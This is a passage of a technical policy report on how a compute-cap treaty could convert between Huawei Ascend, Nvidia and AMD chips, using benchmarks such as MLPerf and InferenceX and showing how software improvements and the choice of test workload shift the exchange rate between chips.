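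Reports differ on how the 950DT running M4 compares with Nvidia's GB300. *Huawei's Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4* (Downing, 2026) describes the 950DT as level with GB300s running rival models. *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (中国宁波网, 2026), reprinted from a Xinhua newspaper, uses test data from SemiAnalysis and puts M4's throughput at three times that of Kimi K3.1 on a GB300. It adds that the 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and 13% of its computing power. The 13% figure is close to the ratio of the two chips' 4-bit peaks.

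If the threefold lead were used as the exchange rate, one 950DT would count as three GB300s. Under a cap of one million GB300s, China could then hold only 333,000 950DTs, whereas a ratio based on peak performance would allow several million. Radar Digital points out that the two models have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't show that Huawei's hardware is better.

The earlier example shows how the mistake arises. Suppose the limit is still 100 tokens per second and there are still 20 billion bytes of parameters per chip, but an older model needs 4 billion bytes of cache per user and a newer one needs 1 billion.

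| | 950DT (tokens/s) | B300 (tokens/s) | 950DTs per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, large cache | 500 | 1,500 | 3 |
| Newer model, small cache | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3 |

The newer model runs a third faster on a 950DT than the older model does on a B300, although the B300 is three times as fast as the 950DT with either model. Separating the chip's effect from the model's would require running M4 on a GB300 or Kimi K3.1 on a 950DT. Outsiders could not run M4 when it came out, because MiniMax had announced open weights but had not yet published them.

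Differences of this size are common between models. According to Nvidia, MiniMax's previous model, M3, decodes 15 times as fast as M2 and handles prefill 9 times as fast when the text is a million tokens long. M3 gains this speed by attending only to the relevant parts of the text.

According to 东方财富网's *逼近3万亿、榨干两颗国芯* (2026), MiniMax went further with M4 because it was short of computing power and memory. A new attention method cut the cache to a quarter of its previous size. MFlashKV then moved much of the remaining cache from the chip's high-bandwidth memory to solid-state drives (SSDs), which are far cheaper and slower. 杨 (2026), in *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV*, explains that M4 selects parts of the cache two layers before it needs them, so the chip can fetch them while it is still computing.

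According to 快科技's *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026), this version reached 99.3% of the throughput of one that kept the whole cache in high-bandwidth memory. The extra capacity for users raised output by up to 39%. The median time per token was 14.2 milliseconds, or about 70 tokens per second per user, so these results probably come from a different test than the 1,589 figure. MFlashKV also weakens any treaty limit on a chip's memory capacity, because the owner can add ordinary drives.

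Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek designed its V4 model partly for Ascend inference and served some customers on Huawei chips from the day of release. For texts of a million tokens, V4's cache is a fiftieth of its former size. In June, Shan and colleagues were planning to test V4 on Huawei's chips and on Nvidia's H200 and B200 with the same benchmark software. That would keep the model constant and remove the main flaw in the M4 comparison.

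However, designing a model around Ascend's limits doesn't always narrow the gap with Nvidia when both chips run that model. A smaller cache leaves fewer bytes to read, so the chip does more operations per byte. Once the 950DT reaches its arithmetic limit, further memory savings speed up only the B300, whose advantage rises from 2 times towards 4.5 times. The designs that favour Ascend on any comparison are those that suit its circuits, such as the matrix dimensions Huawei chose for its Pangu model, or the 8-bit integers that the 910C uses because it lacks 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

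If each side tested with its own model, Chinese developers would have an incentive to submit an old or inefficient one. A throughput rule would therefore need both sides to use the same model, and negotiators would argue over which one because the choice could change the count by millions of chips.

### Serving on Ascend without Huawei's engineers

Huawei's own engineers tuned the CloudMatrix system. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a July field study on a machine with 16 Ascend 910s. The study ran two jobs with the Ascend version of vLLM, an open-source serving engine. In one, a compact version of DeepSeek V4 graded other models' answers to tens of thousands of questions. In the other, a variant of the same model answered questions about images.

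Yu had to apply twelve patches to the Ascend software before both jobs worked. Several features that normally raise throughput failed or were too unreliable to use:

- Splitting intermediate results among the chips failed on the image job, because the image data arrived whole.
- A fast kernel for routing tokens to experts crashed while the image model was starting up.
- Recording a series of operations for the chip to replay worked for the text model, with a warning about crashes and hangs. Yu left it off for the image model.
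- Multi-token prediction, which Huawei had used in its own tests, was unstable enough that Yu judged it safest to turn it off.

One bug was harder to notice because it corrupted the image model's output without stopping it. Other errors, in Huawei's kernels, crashed the service under heavy load, so Yu set up a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary. Throughput on the grading job peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, total throughput fell and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

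Both jobs eventually ran correctly, and the image model scored at least as well as it did in its original framework. Yu concludes that engineering work, rather than hardware, accounts for most of the cost of using such a system, but doesn't estimate hours or money.

Yu's study can't supply an exchange rate because it ran nothing on Nvidia chips for comparison. Yu also calls the speed measurements coarse and chose jobs that strained the least mature parts of the software. Shan and colleagues give a more favourable picture of the same model family, finding that only Huawei's and Nvidia's software stacks had working support for V4 on the day of its release. But they analysed Huawei's own configuration on the newer 950DT. A treaty that rated Ascend chips by Huawei's best result would count performance a university laboratory could not get towards that laboratory's limit. If the treaty used the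 laboratory's result instead, it would underrate the chips held by Huawei and its large customers and so let them hold too many.

### Nvidia's H20

The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale to China under the export rules, raises the same problem on the American side. Its 16-bit peak is 148 TFLOP/s, about 15% of the H100's, but it reads 4 trillion bytes per second from memory, compared with the H100's 3.35 trillion. By TPP, 6.7 H20s equal one H100. IFP describes the H20 as not particularly fast in training but 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is almost exactly its advantage in memory bandwidth. By that inference speed, 0.83 of an H20 equals one H100.

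IFP objected to Chinese orders for about 1.3 million H20s. Those chips amount to 195,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, but 1.56 million by IFP's inference figure, eight times as many. IFP proposed either controlling every data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory or adding memory bandwidth to the criteria for export controls. The United States added memory bandwidth to its criteria in January 2026.

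A treaty cap based on TPP would let both countries exploit the same gap. The United States could fill a cap of one million H100-equivalents with 6.7 million H20s and get the decode throughput of 8 million H100s. Nvidia or Huawei could do this by designing chips with fast memory and little arithmetic capacity, without slowing its software or hiding anything from inspectors. The extra capacity would be useful for training as well as for serving customers. IFP notes that developers now use inference to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on tasks.

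### Choosing the conditions

In serving, the ratio of an Ascend chip's throughput to an Nvidia chip's varies with the conditions of the test. A treaty that relied on this ratio would have to fix at least the model and number format, the lengths of prompts and answers, the latency limit, the treatment of stored results, the share of correct guesses in multi-token prediction, and the weight given to prefill and decode.

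The parties could use the roofline to include memory without running any model. They could agree on a number of operations per byte and rate each chip at the lower of its compute and memory-bandwidth limits. At 400 operations per byte, one B300 would equal 3.2 950DTs. At 100, one H100 would equal about 1.1 H20s, compared with 6.7 by TPP. Like TPP, the rating would be a single number based only on hardware.

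The choice of 400 or 100 would be political. China would want a high figure, which would bring the rate close to 4.5 950DTs per B300, and the United States would want a low one, which would reduce it to 2. The rating would also leave out the connections between chips. When Zuo and colleagues overlapped communication with computation, decode on the 910C sped up by only 6–9%, while SGLang's developers reported 35% from a similar change on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to Huawei's faster network, which left less waiting time to remove.

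## Repeated tests of the same chip: how software changes the ratio

Engineers keep improving a chip's software after the chip ships, so an exchange rate based on delivered throughput can start going out of date as soon as negotiators agree on it. In repeated tests of the same chip on the same task, training on Nvidia's H100, which already had mature software, sped up by about a quarter in a year. Serving a new model on an AMD chip sped up more than tenfold in three weeks, when the software had only just begun to support that model.

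### How a fixed rate drifts

Define a chip's software gain as its throughput today divided by its throughput when the parties signed, on the same task. If the treaty set its exchange rate by throughput, the correct rate today is

rate today = rate at signature × (software gain of the Nvidia chip ÷ software gain of the Ascend chip)

The table applies this to an invented rate of 2 Ascend chips per Nvidia chip.

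| | Nvidia gain | Ascend gain | Correct rate today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stacks improve equally | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Ascend catches up | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia pulls ahead | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

If Ascend catches up and the treaty still uses a rate of 2, China is allowed to hold 54% more chips than equal throughput requires. If both software stacks improve equally, the rate stays correct, although each country gets 1.7 times as much work from its existing chips. A rate based on peak performance stays the same in all of these cases because software does not change the peak.

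Peak performance also limits the drift, because software can raise training throughput by at most a factor of 1 ÷ MFU if the number format stays the same. A chip at 40% MFU can improve by at most a factor of 2.5, and a chip at 20% by a factor of 5. The side with the lower MFU therefore has more room to improve, though its engineers may not achieve those gains.

### Nvidia's chips

The longest series come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit results on fixed tasks. Nvidia reported that software alone made a single H100 server up to 17% faster at training in the chip's first six months of results. It also reported that, between June 2023 and June 2024, 512 H100s became 27% faster at training a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and reached 904 TFLOP/s each. Nvidia's *Peak Training* shows a gain of only about 1.3 times from the benchmark's introduction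 to a later round, so most of the gain came in the first year. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters became 26% faster on the same number of chips.

An H100 running at 904 TFLOP/s reaches 46% of its 8-bit peak, so perfect software could have made it at most 2.2 times as fast. Nvidia's Salvator told VentureBeat that software typically yields 2 to 2.5 times more performance over the life of a chip architecture.

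Serving has improved faster. Nvidia reported in April 2026 that a rack of GB300s delivered up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second in the MLPerf server test with DeepSeek-R1 as it had six months earlier. The cloud company Nebius achieved that result, while another, CoreWeave, reported gains of 2 times in the same test and 1.6 times in the offline version, which has no latency limit. The gain therefore depended on who tuned the software and which test they ran. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a further gain of up to 1.6 times in the following round, but the two maximum gains may come from different tasks, so multiplying them would be wrong.

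SemiAnalysis measures more often, rerunning popular models on the same chips as new software appears in its open benchmark, InferenceX. Shan and colleagues used it to track DeepSeek V4 Pro from its release in April 2026. On Nvidia's B200, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second, throughput rose in six weeks from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. At 2.17 kilowatts per chip, throughput per chip rose from about 650 to 1,085 tokens per second. Throughput on the B300 tripled in less than a week with a different serving engine.

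DeepSeek V4 had a new kind of attention that needed new kernels, so most of the tuning was still to do even on Nvidia's chips, although CUDA had been in use for almost two decades. A treaty that tested chips on each new model at release would keep measuring them when their performance was least settled.

The same release shows why a speed test must also check the output. Nvidia's serving engine, TensorRT-LLM, had a kernel built for models with an internal width of 4,096, while V4 Pro has a width of 7,168. A safety check stopped the engine from running the model, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of fixing the kernel. For more than a week, the engine ran V4 Pro at its default settings without crashing but produced invalid text.

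### AMD's MI355X

AMD's software stack, ROCm, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so results on the MI355X give some idea of how much a less mature stack can improve. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* tracks one model in one 8-bit format on the same chips from February to May 2026.

| Speed for each user (tokens/s) | 20 February (tokens/s per chip) | 19 May (tokens/s per chip) | Gain |
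|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,259 | 4,861 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 859 | 4,449 | 5.2 |
| 35 | 612 | 4,114 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 192 | 3,660 | 19.0 |

The article's headline reports the gain of 19. In February the chips could serve each user at no more than about 41 tokens per second, and they came close to that speed only when handling four requests at a time. The comparison at 40 tokens per second is therefore between a system at its limit and one well below its limit. The ratio would have moved five times as far under a treaty that tested at 40 tokens per second as under one that tested at 20.

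The headline gain was even larger on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports a 110.5-fold increase in throughput in 26 days, from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the starting rate is about 2 TFLOP/s, or 0.04% of the chip's 8-bit peak, because many operations ran on slow general-purpose code. The model also later switched from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. A fairer comparison starts on 2 May, when the 4-bit version first worked. At 10 tokens per second per user, throughput then rose 12.8-fold in 19 days, from 169 to 2,162 tokens per second per chip.

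Even then, Nvidia's B200 had about five times the throughput of the MI355X at 15 to 30 tokens per second per user, with the same model, number format and serving engine. The MI355X has a 12% higher peak than the B200 and the same memory bandwidth, so SemiAnalysis attributes the gap almost entirely to software. One B200 was equivalent to 0.89 of an MI355X by peak specifications, but to about five by throughput on 22 May.

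Three weeks earlier, the throughput rate would have been far higher. At 20 tokens per second per user, the MI355X's throughput rose by a factor of 14.3 between 2 and 21 May. If the B200 had not improved in that time, one B200 would have equalled about 70 MI355Xs on 2 May. If the B200's throughput had tripled, as the B300's did in a week, the figure would still have been about 24. A treaty signed in June using measurements from early May would have given AMD's side several times too many chips.

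In May, SemiAnalysis thought AMD could realistically catch up with the B200 within a couple of weeks. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that in August the MI355X was still behind at high throughput on a new benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports that Nvidia led by a factor of more than 20 on the same benchmark at 90 tokens per second per user, running Qwen3.5, the model in the table above. AMD's gains on short conversations had not carried over to long ones. The ratio between two chips in a treaty would therefore drift differently on different tasks, and a side could concentrate its tuning on tasks the treaty did not test.

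The software version mattered just as much. AMD's engineers had put most of their 31 optimisations for V4 Pro into a separate branch of the serving engine. SemiAnalysis expected the main version to be an order of magnitude slower until AMD merged the changes into it.

### Where the gains come from

A better kernel does the same operation with less waiting. He et al. describe how their AI agent rewrote the backward pass of attention for the H100. The first version took 5.19 milliseconds. The agent then assigned some of the chip's threads to fetch data and others to compute, which at first slowed the kernel to between 6.3 and 6.9 milliseconds. Rearranging the data in memory cut the time to 2.22 milliseconds, and smaller changes cut it to 1.90, compared with 2.48 for Nvidia's own library. Gains often come in jumps like this because several changes help only in combination.

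Fusing operations into one kernel reduces memory traffic, because separate kernels normally each read their inputs from memory and write their results back for the next one. At the end of a training step, Nvidia's Megatron framework makes three passes over the parameters, to limit the gradients, update the parameters and copy them into 16-bit form. The AI-written framework does all three in one pass.

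Overlap lets a chip compute while it exchanges data with others. If a step needs some time for computing and some for communication, perfect overlap gives

speed-up = (computing time + communication time) ÷ the longer of the two

DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel divides a model's experts into groups, so a chip can exchange tokens for one group while it computes another. Overlapping communication and computation in this way can at most double the speed. Shan and colleagues cite a theoretical speed-up of 1.92 times for the smaller V4 model, which implies that communication takes up almost half the time without the overlap.

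Scheduling reduces the time between kernels. An ordinary processor has to start each kernel on the GPU, which causes delays that add up in large clusters. A feature called CUDA Graphs records a series of kernels and starts the whole series with one command, and Nvidia credits it with part of the H100's gain in 2024. Yu left the equivalent Ascend feature off for the image model because of the risk of crashes.

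A program called TileRT compiles the whole decode stage into a single kernel that stays on the GPU. On eight B200s it gave one user 340 tokens per second, three times the best earlier 8-bit result, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. But it could serve only one request at a time, and it produced 160 tokens per second per chip in total, compared with about 240 for a conventional setup on GB300s that gave each user 154. TileRT would therefore raise a chip's rating if the treaty measured speed for one user but lower it if the treaty measured total output.

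He and colleagues recorded the MFU of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 16 H100s after each change to the framework, which shows how much each change contributed.

| Stage | MFU before | MFU after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fused operations | 30.5% | 37.8% | 24% |
| Mostly overlap and scheduling | 37.8% | 41.7% | 10% |
| New matrix and attention kernels | 41.7% | 44.1% | 6% |

Megatron reached 40.3% on the same task, so the first two stages mostly recovered what human engineers had already achieved.

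Making one kernel much faster can have little effect on overall throughput. On the MI355X, a new kernel for choosing experts was up to 6.3 times as fast as the old one, but throughput rose by only 1.9% because choosing experts had taken little of the running time. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the gain on Qwen3.5 to this kernel and two other changes, which added 4.6% and 30% in separate tests. Multiplied together, the three gains come to a factor of only about 1.4. Much of the rest probably came from a change in settings, since the engine divided the model among eight chips in February but among two or four by April.

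### Gains that change the computation

Starting kernels faster or overlapping communication can leave the result exactly the same. Other changes keep the mathematics but alter the rounding, because a computer can get a slightly different sum when it adds numbers in a different order. On an Ascend chip, the AI-written framework for a model with 130 million parameters rose from 9.7% to 15.3% MFU while matching the original exactly, mostly by running a checksum of the gradients in parallel with other work. MFU reached 24.9% once the agent only had to match the quality of training.

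DeepSeek, by contrast, gave up some speed to make results reproducible, writing kernels for V4 that always add numbers in the same order. So an inspector who found a faster kernel than DeepSeek's could not conclude that DeepSeek was understating a rating.

Lower-precision formats change the computation itself. In May the MI355X served Qwen3.5 in 8-bit arithmetic at 2,959 tokens per second per chip, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. A later 4-bit run reached 6,209 tokens per second per chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on MI355X*. This 2.1-fold gain reflects both the new format and newer software.

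The exchange rate can also change when both sides switch number formats. In the earlier prefill example, switching to 4-bit arithmetic raised the rate from 4.5 Ascend 950s per B300 to 6.75. The older Ascend 910C would gain no arithmetic speed from the switch because it has no 4-bit floating-point circuits. Parties could prevent this drift by fixing the number format in the treaty, but the rating would then measure work that customers had stopped doing.

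### The Ascend stack in 2026

Ascend has no public series of repeated tests as detailed as those for Nvidia and AMD. Huawei raised the MFU of its Pangu Ultra MoE run from 18.9% to 30.0%, but this was a single project, and the cluster grew during it. The main argument for expecting faster gains in future is based on who is now working on the software.

Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025. It is also connecting Ascend to widely used tools such as PyTorch and vLLM and has committed tens of thousands of chips to outside developers, Epoch AI reports. The Ascend 950 adds circuits for the style of parallel programming that CUDA uses, which should make Nvidia code easier to adapt. CANN already uses many of the techniques described above. For DeepSeek V4, it combines communication and computation in single kernels and uses a small processor inside the Ascend chip to plan the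 attention work, which avoids a slow exchange with the server. When DeepSeek released its earlier V3 and R1 models, only CUDA worked with them from the first day.

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend support for several of the tools it uses to run its own models. Shan and Patel list

- TileLang, a language for writing kernels
- DeepGEMM, for multiplying matrices
- DeepEP, for sending tokens between experts on different chips
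- FlashMLA, for attention
- TileKernels and DeepSelect, two further packages

Shan and Patel describe the release as part of an exchange. Huawei needs a leading AI developer to prove its chips because it has none of its own, while DeepSeek needs more computing power than it can buy. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028 or even 2027.

Epoch AI explains how such exchanges could become self-reinforcing. AI developers push chips to their limits and find the bottlenecks, Huawei fixes them in CANN and in its next chips, and better chips attract more developers. Much of Nvidia's lead in software came from the same cycle. Chinese developers have a strong reason to join in because they are short of computing power, and they tend to publish their work. But Epoch AI thinks the cycle has barely begun. It considers CANN years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese developers still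 choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

Shan and Patel, by contrast, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". The two views may differ partly because they describe different users. DeepSeek has its own kernel engineers and Huawei's help, while Yu, working on an older Ascend machine in July, needed twelve patches to get two jobs running. If so, Ascend's gains will probably reach DeepSeek's models before other people's, and how the exchange rate changes will depend on whose model the treaty uses.

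DeepSeek's work can also speed up both companies' chips. According to *DeepSeek V4*, from the newsletter zerofuturetech, DeepSeek's own paper reports that MegaMoE sped up inference by 1.5 to 1.7 times on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. An equal speedup on both does not change the ratio between them. TileLang could have a similar effect, since it lets engineers write kernels for both companies' chips in one language.

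A cap would strengthen these incentives. When a country can't add chips, better software is one of the few ways left to get more computing done, and that applies to American companies as much as to Chinese ones.

### Frameworks written by AI

AI agents could make up for some of Ascend's shortage of experienced outside programmers. ForgeTrain, a system built by He and colleagues, gives an agent an existing framework to copy. The agent must first reproduce the framework's results bit for bit. It may then make any change that speeds up training, provided that the model still learns as well. After each change, a separate program that the agent cannot edit runs real training and rejects the change if it fails.

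| Model | Chip | MFU with standard software | MFU with AI-written software | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 billion | H100 | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| Dense, 8 billion | H100 | 48.7% | 51.2% | 5.2% |
| Sparse, 16 billion | H100 | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% |
| Dense, 1 billion | Ascend 910 | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| Dense, 130 million | Ascend 910 | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |

For the model that ran on both chips, the formula gives a drift of 1.047 ÷ 1.155, or 0.91, which explains the fall from 3.8 to 3.5 Ascend chips per H100 described earlier. But the sparse model on the H100 gained more than the 1-billion-parameter model on Ascend. Models that start with low MFU seem to gain a lot on either company's chips, so AI-written software would narrow the gap most on tasks where Ascend is furthest behind.

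In one run on H100s, the AI-written framework took only about ten hours to overtake Megatron and reached its final speed two to three days later. The agent needed 3 to 5 accepted rounds of changes to overtake the standard software on Ascend, compared with roughly 12 to 20 on the H100. China would not need American AI for this, since GLM-5.2, a Chinese AI, wrote a framework for the smallest model that reached 24.9% MFU on Ascend, against 23.0% for the standard software.

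The faster frameworks also trained models about as well. After 48,000 steps on Ascend, the 1-billion-parameter model's training loss, a measure of its prediction errors, differed by 0.0001 between the two frameworks. Its average score on eight tests was 38.2 with the AI-written framework and 38.9 with Huawei's. Individual scores varied more. On a test of school mathematics, the model trained with the AI-written framework scored four points lower.

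He and colleagues have not shown that the method works for larger models, and nobody yet knows how hard the AI-written frameworks will be to maintain. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the gain fell from 15.5% on two Ascend chips to 10% on 32. The method also needs a correct framework to copy, which a model with a new design may not have. SemiAnalysis found a similar limit with TileRT, where AI agents speed up tuning within known patterns but new kinds of optimisation still require experts.

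Even so, a method that takes days could be repeated many times during a treaty that lasts several years. Negotiators should expect AI to remove much of the software gap on established models, and they can estimate how much the exchange rate might then change. Huawei's engineers reached about 80% of peak when multiplying matrices alone, which is a generous ceiling for a whole training run. If Ascend rose from 46.4% to 80% on the 1-billion-parameter model while the H100 stayed at 50.8%, the correct rate would fall from 3.5 to 2.0. If both chips reached 80%, it would be 3.2, the rate given by peak performance.

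Software can change the ratio much more in serving. After all of AMD's improvements, the MI355X still used only about 2% of its 4-bit peak on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

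## Standard benchmarks as a treaty's reference workload

A treaty based on delivered throughput would need a reference workload, a fixed task with agreed rules for running it. MLPerf is the best-developed set of such tasks. MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members, runs it, and MLPerf's rules already cover many of the questions negotiators would face. But MLCommons wrote them to stop companies from overstating their chips' speed, whereas a compute cap would tempt companies to understate it. MLPerf also has no recent result from Huawei.

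### Training to a quality target

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model on a given dataset to a set quality. For example, the image-recognition network ResNet-50 had to classify 75.9% of test images correctly, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

The quality target is needed because raw speed is easy to inflate. A system can often process more examples per second by taking them in larger batches, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less from each example. Dell's *MLPerf training introduction* gives this as the reason not to use throughput as the main measure. According to AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*, MLPerf's designers called time to train the "least bad choice". A quality target would also catch some of the faults described earlier, in which training ran at full speed but went wrong.

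How quickly a model learns depends partly on chance, so companies run each task several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. MLCommons puts the remaining error at very roughly 2.5% either way for image tasks and 5% for others. If one chip's score is 5% too high and the other's is 5% too low, the ratio between them is off by about 10%. At a rate of 2 Ascend chips per Nvidia chip and a cap of one million Nvidia chips, that error would shift the Ascend cap by about 200,000 chips.

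MLPerf has two divisions. In the open division, companies may change the model. In the closed division, they must use the reference model but may rewrite the program that runs it, as long as the mathematics stays equivalent. According to a presentation by Kanter, who heads MLPerf, they may change things such as the batch size, number format and padding, but not things such as the number of layers or the random order of the data. For a task that trains Llama 3.1 8B, AMD could adjust only the batch size, the learning rate and the number of warm-up samples. The designers feared that without such limits, the benchmark would become a contest in searching for good settings.

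An exchange rate would need closed-division rules, to avoid a repeat of the misleading MiniMax M4 comparison.

### Inference with and without a latency limit

MLPerf Inference runs the same model under several scenarios. In the offline scenario, all requests are available from the start, while in the server scenario they arrive over time and the system must answer within a latency limit. In April 2026, 288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2.49 million tokens per second offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. The latency limit reduced throughput by 38%. In the interactive scenario, which has a tighter limit, Nvidia reported only 250,634 tokens per second, though possibly on fewer chips.

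On several older tasks, the rules also limited how far a company could cut numerical precision by requiring a system to keep at least 99% or 99.9% of the reference accuracy. The organisers release the random seeds for generating requests only a week before the deadline, so entrants have little time to prepare for a particular sequence.

### Review by competitors

MLPerf's rules schedule publication about four weeks after companies submit their results. Each company submits its code, logs and a description of its system, and must review at least one other company's entry. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. A committee decides objections by "grudging consensus" or, failing that, by a vote. Every company that submitted results has one vote, even on objections to its own entry. The schedule also sets a deadline for audit results, and companies must run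 compliance tests on inference entries in the closed division. After publication, any MLCommons member can challenge a result if correcting it would lower performance by more than 5%.

This works because each company wants to catch its rivals' inflated scores. Under a compute cap, American reviewers would instead look for signs that Ascend chips had run too slowly, and Chinese reviewers would look for the same in Nvidia's results. That is harder to prove, because a reviewer can point to a line of code that breaks a rule, but someone usually has to write a faster program to show that the original is needlessly slow. The MLPerf rules also don't require a company to submit its fastest software.

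MLPerf lets a company enter a chip before it goes on sale, but invalidates the result unless the company later enters the chip again with equal or better performance. A treaty could likewise forbid a chip's rating from falling below any throughput it has already demonstrated. This would stop a government from lowering a chip's rating by slowing its software after a good result, but the government could still use slow software from the start.

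A treaty would need to change MLPerf's rules on software. To count as available, an MLPerf system must use software that customers can get, and systems with private software go in a separate research category. If a treaty tested only available software, either side could keep its best version private, so that its chips scored below their real throughput and it could hold too many of them.

MLPerf's voting rules would not suit a treaty either. Nvidia and 20 partner organisations submitted results on Nvidia hardware in November 2026, so a Chinese delegation would be badly outnumbered. With one vote per government instead, every serious dispute would end in a tie. MLPerf breaks ties with the votes of officials who have not submitted results and, as a last resort, with a random number generator. A treaty would need an arbiter that both governments accept.

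### Huawei's early results

When the Ascend 910 was new, Huawei posted an MLPerf result for 512 of the chips training ResNet-50, according to the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights. The cluster was 32% faster than a similar cluster of Nvidia V100s and reached about 90% of the score of 512 A100s, Nvidia's next generation. By that result, 1.11 Ascend 910s equalled one A100. TechInsights puts the 910's 16-bit peak at 256 TFLOP/s and the A100's at 312, so by peak specifications the ratio was 1.22 to one. A throughput rule would therefore have allowed China about 9% fewer chips than a peak rule.

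However, Huawei entered only ResNet-50 and used its own MindSpore framework. The network is tiny by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence of how Huawei's chips perform on large language models.

The Chinese research institute Peng Cheng Laboratory entered 64 Ascend 910s in the MLPerf benchmarks in June 2021 (Russell, 2021, *Latest MLPerf Results*). Huawei was not among the 17 organisations in the MLPerf training round of November 2024 (AIwire, 2024), the 20 a year later (insideHPC, 2025, *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*) or the 24 in June 2026 (MLCommons, 2026). Entrants in the June 2026 round used 13 kinds of accelerator.

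MLPerf has since retired ResNet-50 from its training suite, so nobody can compare Huawei's old result with the current round. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* forbid comparing MLPerf results with results from outside MLPerf, so Huawei's own measurements on the CloudMatrix machine could not substitute for an MLPerf entry.

Companies choose whether to enter MLPerf, and which tasks to run. In the April 2026 inference round, Google did not submit its current TPU and AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. In September, AMD took first place on that model with 512 MI355Xs, while Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries used 288 chips, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes the April results as only partly comparable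 because each company chose its own models, scenarios and system sizes. A treaty that used MLPerf would have to make every task compulsory.

Ascend's different design does not in itself rule out the use of standard benchmarks. Google (2026) published ten results in the November training round on its Ironwood TPUs and on Nvidia GPUs, even though the two kinds of chip have quite different software stacks.

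### Chinese standards

China has been developing a comparable benchmark since 2019, when its method for testing AI servers came out as an industry association standard, CESA 1169. The IEEE, an international engineering body, published a version in 2022. According to SESEC's *China’s Efforts in Performance Benchmarking for AI Server Systems*, a subcommittee of China's national standards system then worked with 16 Chinese and foreign manufacturers on a national standard covering single servers, clusters and larger computing facilities. The resulting standard, *Artificial Intelligence Server System Performance Testing Method* (2024), covers both training and inference and names the China Electronics Technology Standardization Institute as the holder of a patent on part of the method.

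AISBench is a software tool for testing models while they serve users. Its documentation describes measurements of accuracy, latency and throughput, including stress tests at heavy load. Huawei's *Performance/Accuracy Test Tool*, a page in its Ascend documentation, recommends AISBench for Huawei's own serving engine and says it also works with open-source engines such as vLLM and SGLang. Huawei's engineers therefore already use a tool that could run a common inference test. But companies run AISBench on their own servers, without the review by rivals that gives MLPerf results most of their credibility.

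Each government would probably distrust a benchmark that the other side's companies control. The IEEE version might be an easier starting point for a joint suite, because it began in China and an international body published it.

### Which tasks to include

MLPerf's tasks already include Chinese models. The June 2026 training round added DeepSeek-V3, and the November round added reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Chinese engineers know both models well, and either would be a more natural choice for a joint test than a private American model.

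The choice of task changes the exchange rate even between two chips from the same company. Nvidia (2026) compared its new Vera Rubin system with the GB300 on all seven tasks in the November round:

| Task | Chips of each type | Vera Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5 | 64 | 1.4 |
| Training gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6 |
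| Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | 72 | 1.5 |
| Training Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| Training the image generator FLUX.1 | 72 | 1.5 |
| Training the recommender DLRMv4 | 128 | 1.4 |

Under a cap of one million GB300s or their equivalent, the United States could hold 500,000 Vera Rubin chips if the treaty used DeepSeek-V3, or 714,000 if it used the recommender. Both chips run CUDA, so the gap can't be explained by one company's software being more mature than another's.

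Inference could widen it further. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that throughput per watt rose more than 10 times from one generation to the next on MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of serving AI agents. However, a cap on chips would need throughput per chip.

### Who writes and tunes the program

The simplest rule would require both sides to run the same program unmodified. That would favour whichever chip the program was written for. A CUDA kernel doesn't run on Ascend, and even a program in a shared framework such as PyTorch relies on kernels that have to be tuned for each chip. The MI355X's first results on DeepSeek V4 Pro showed how far a chip can fall behind without tuned kernels.

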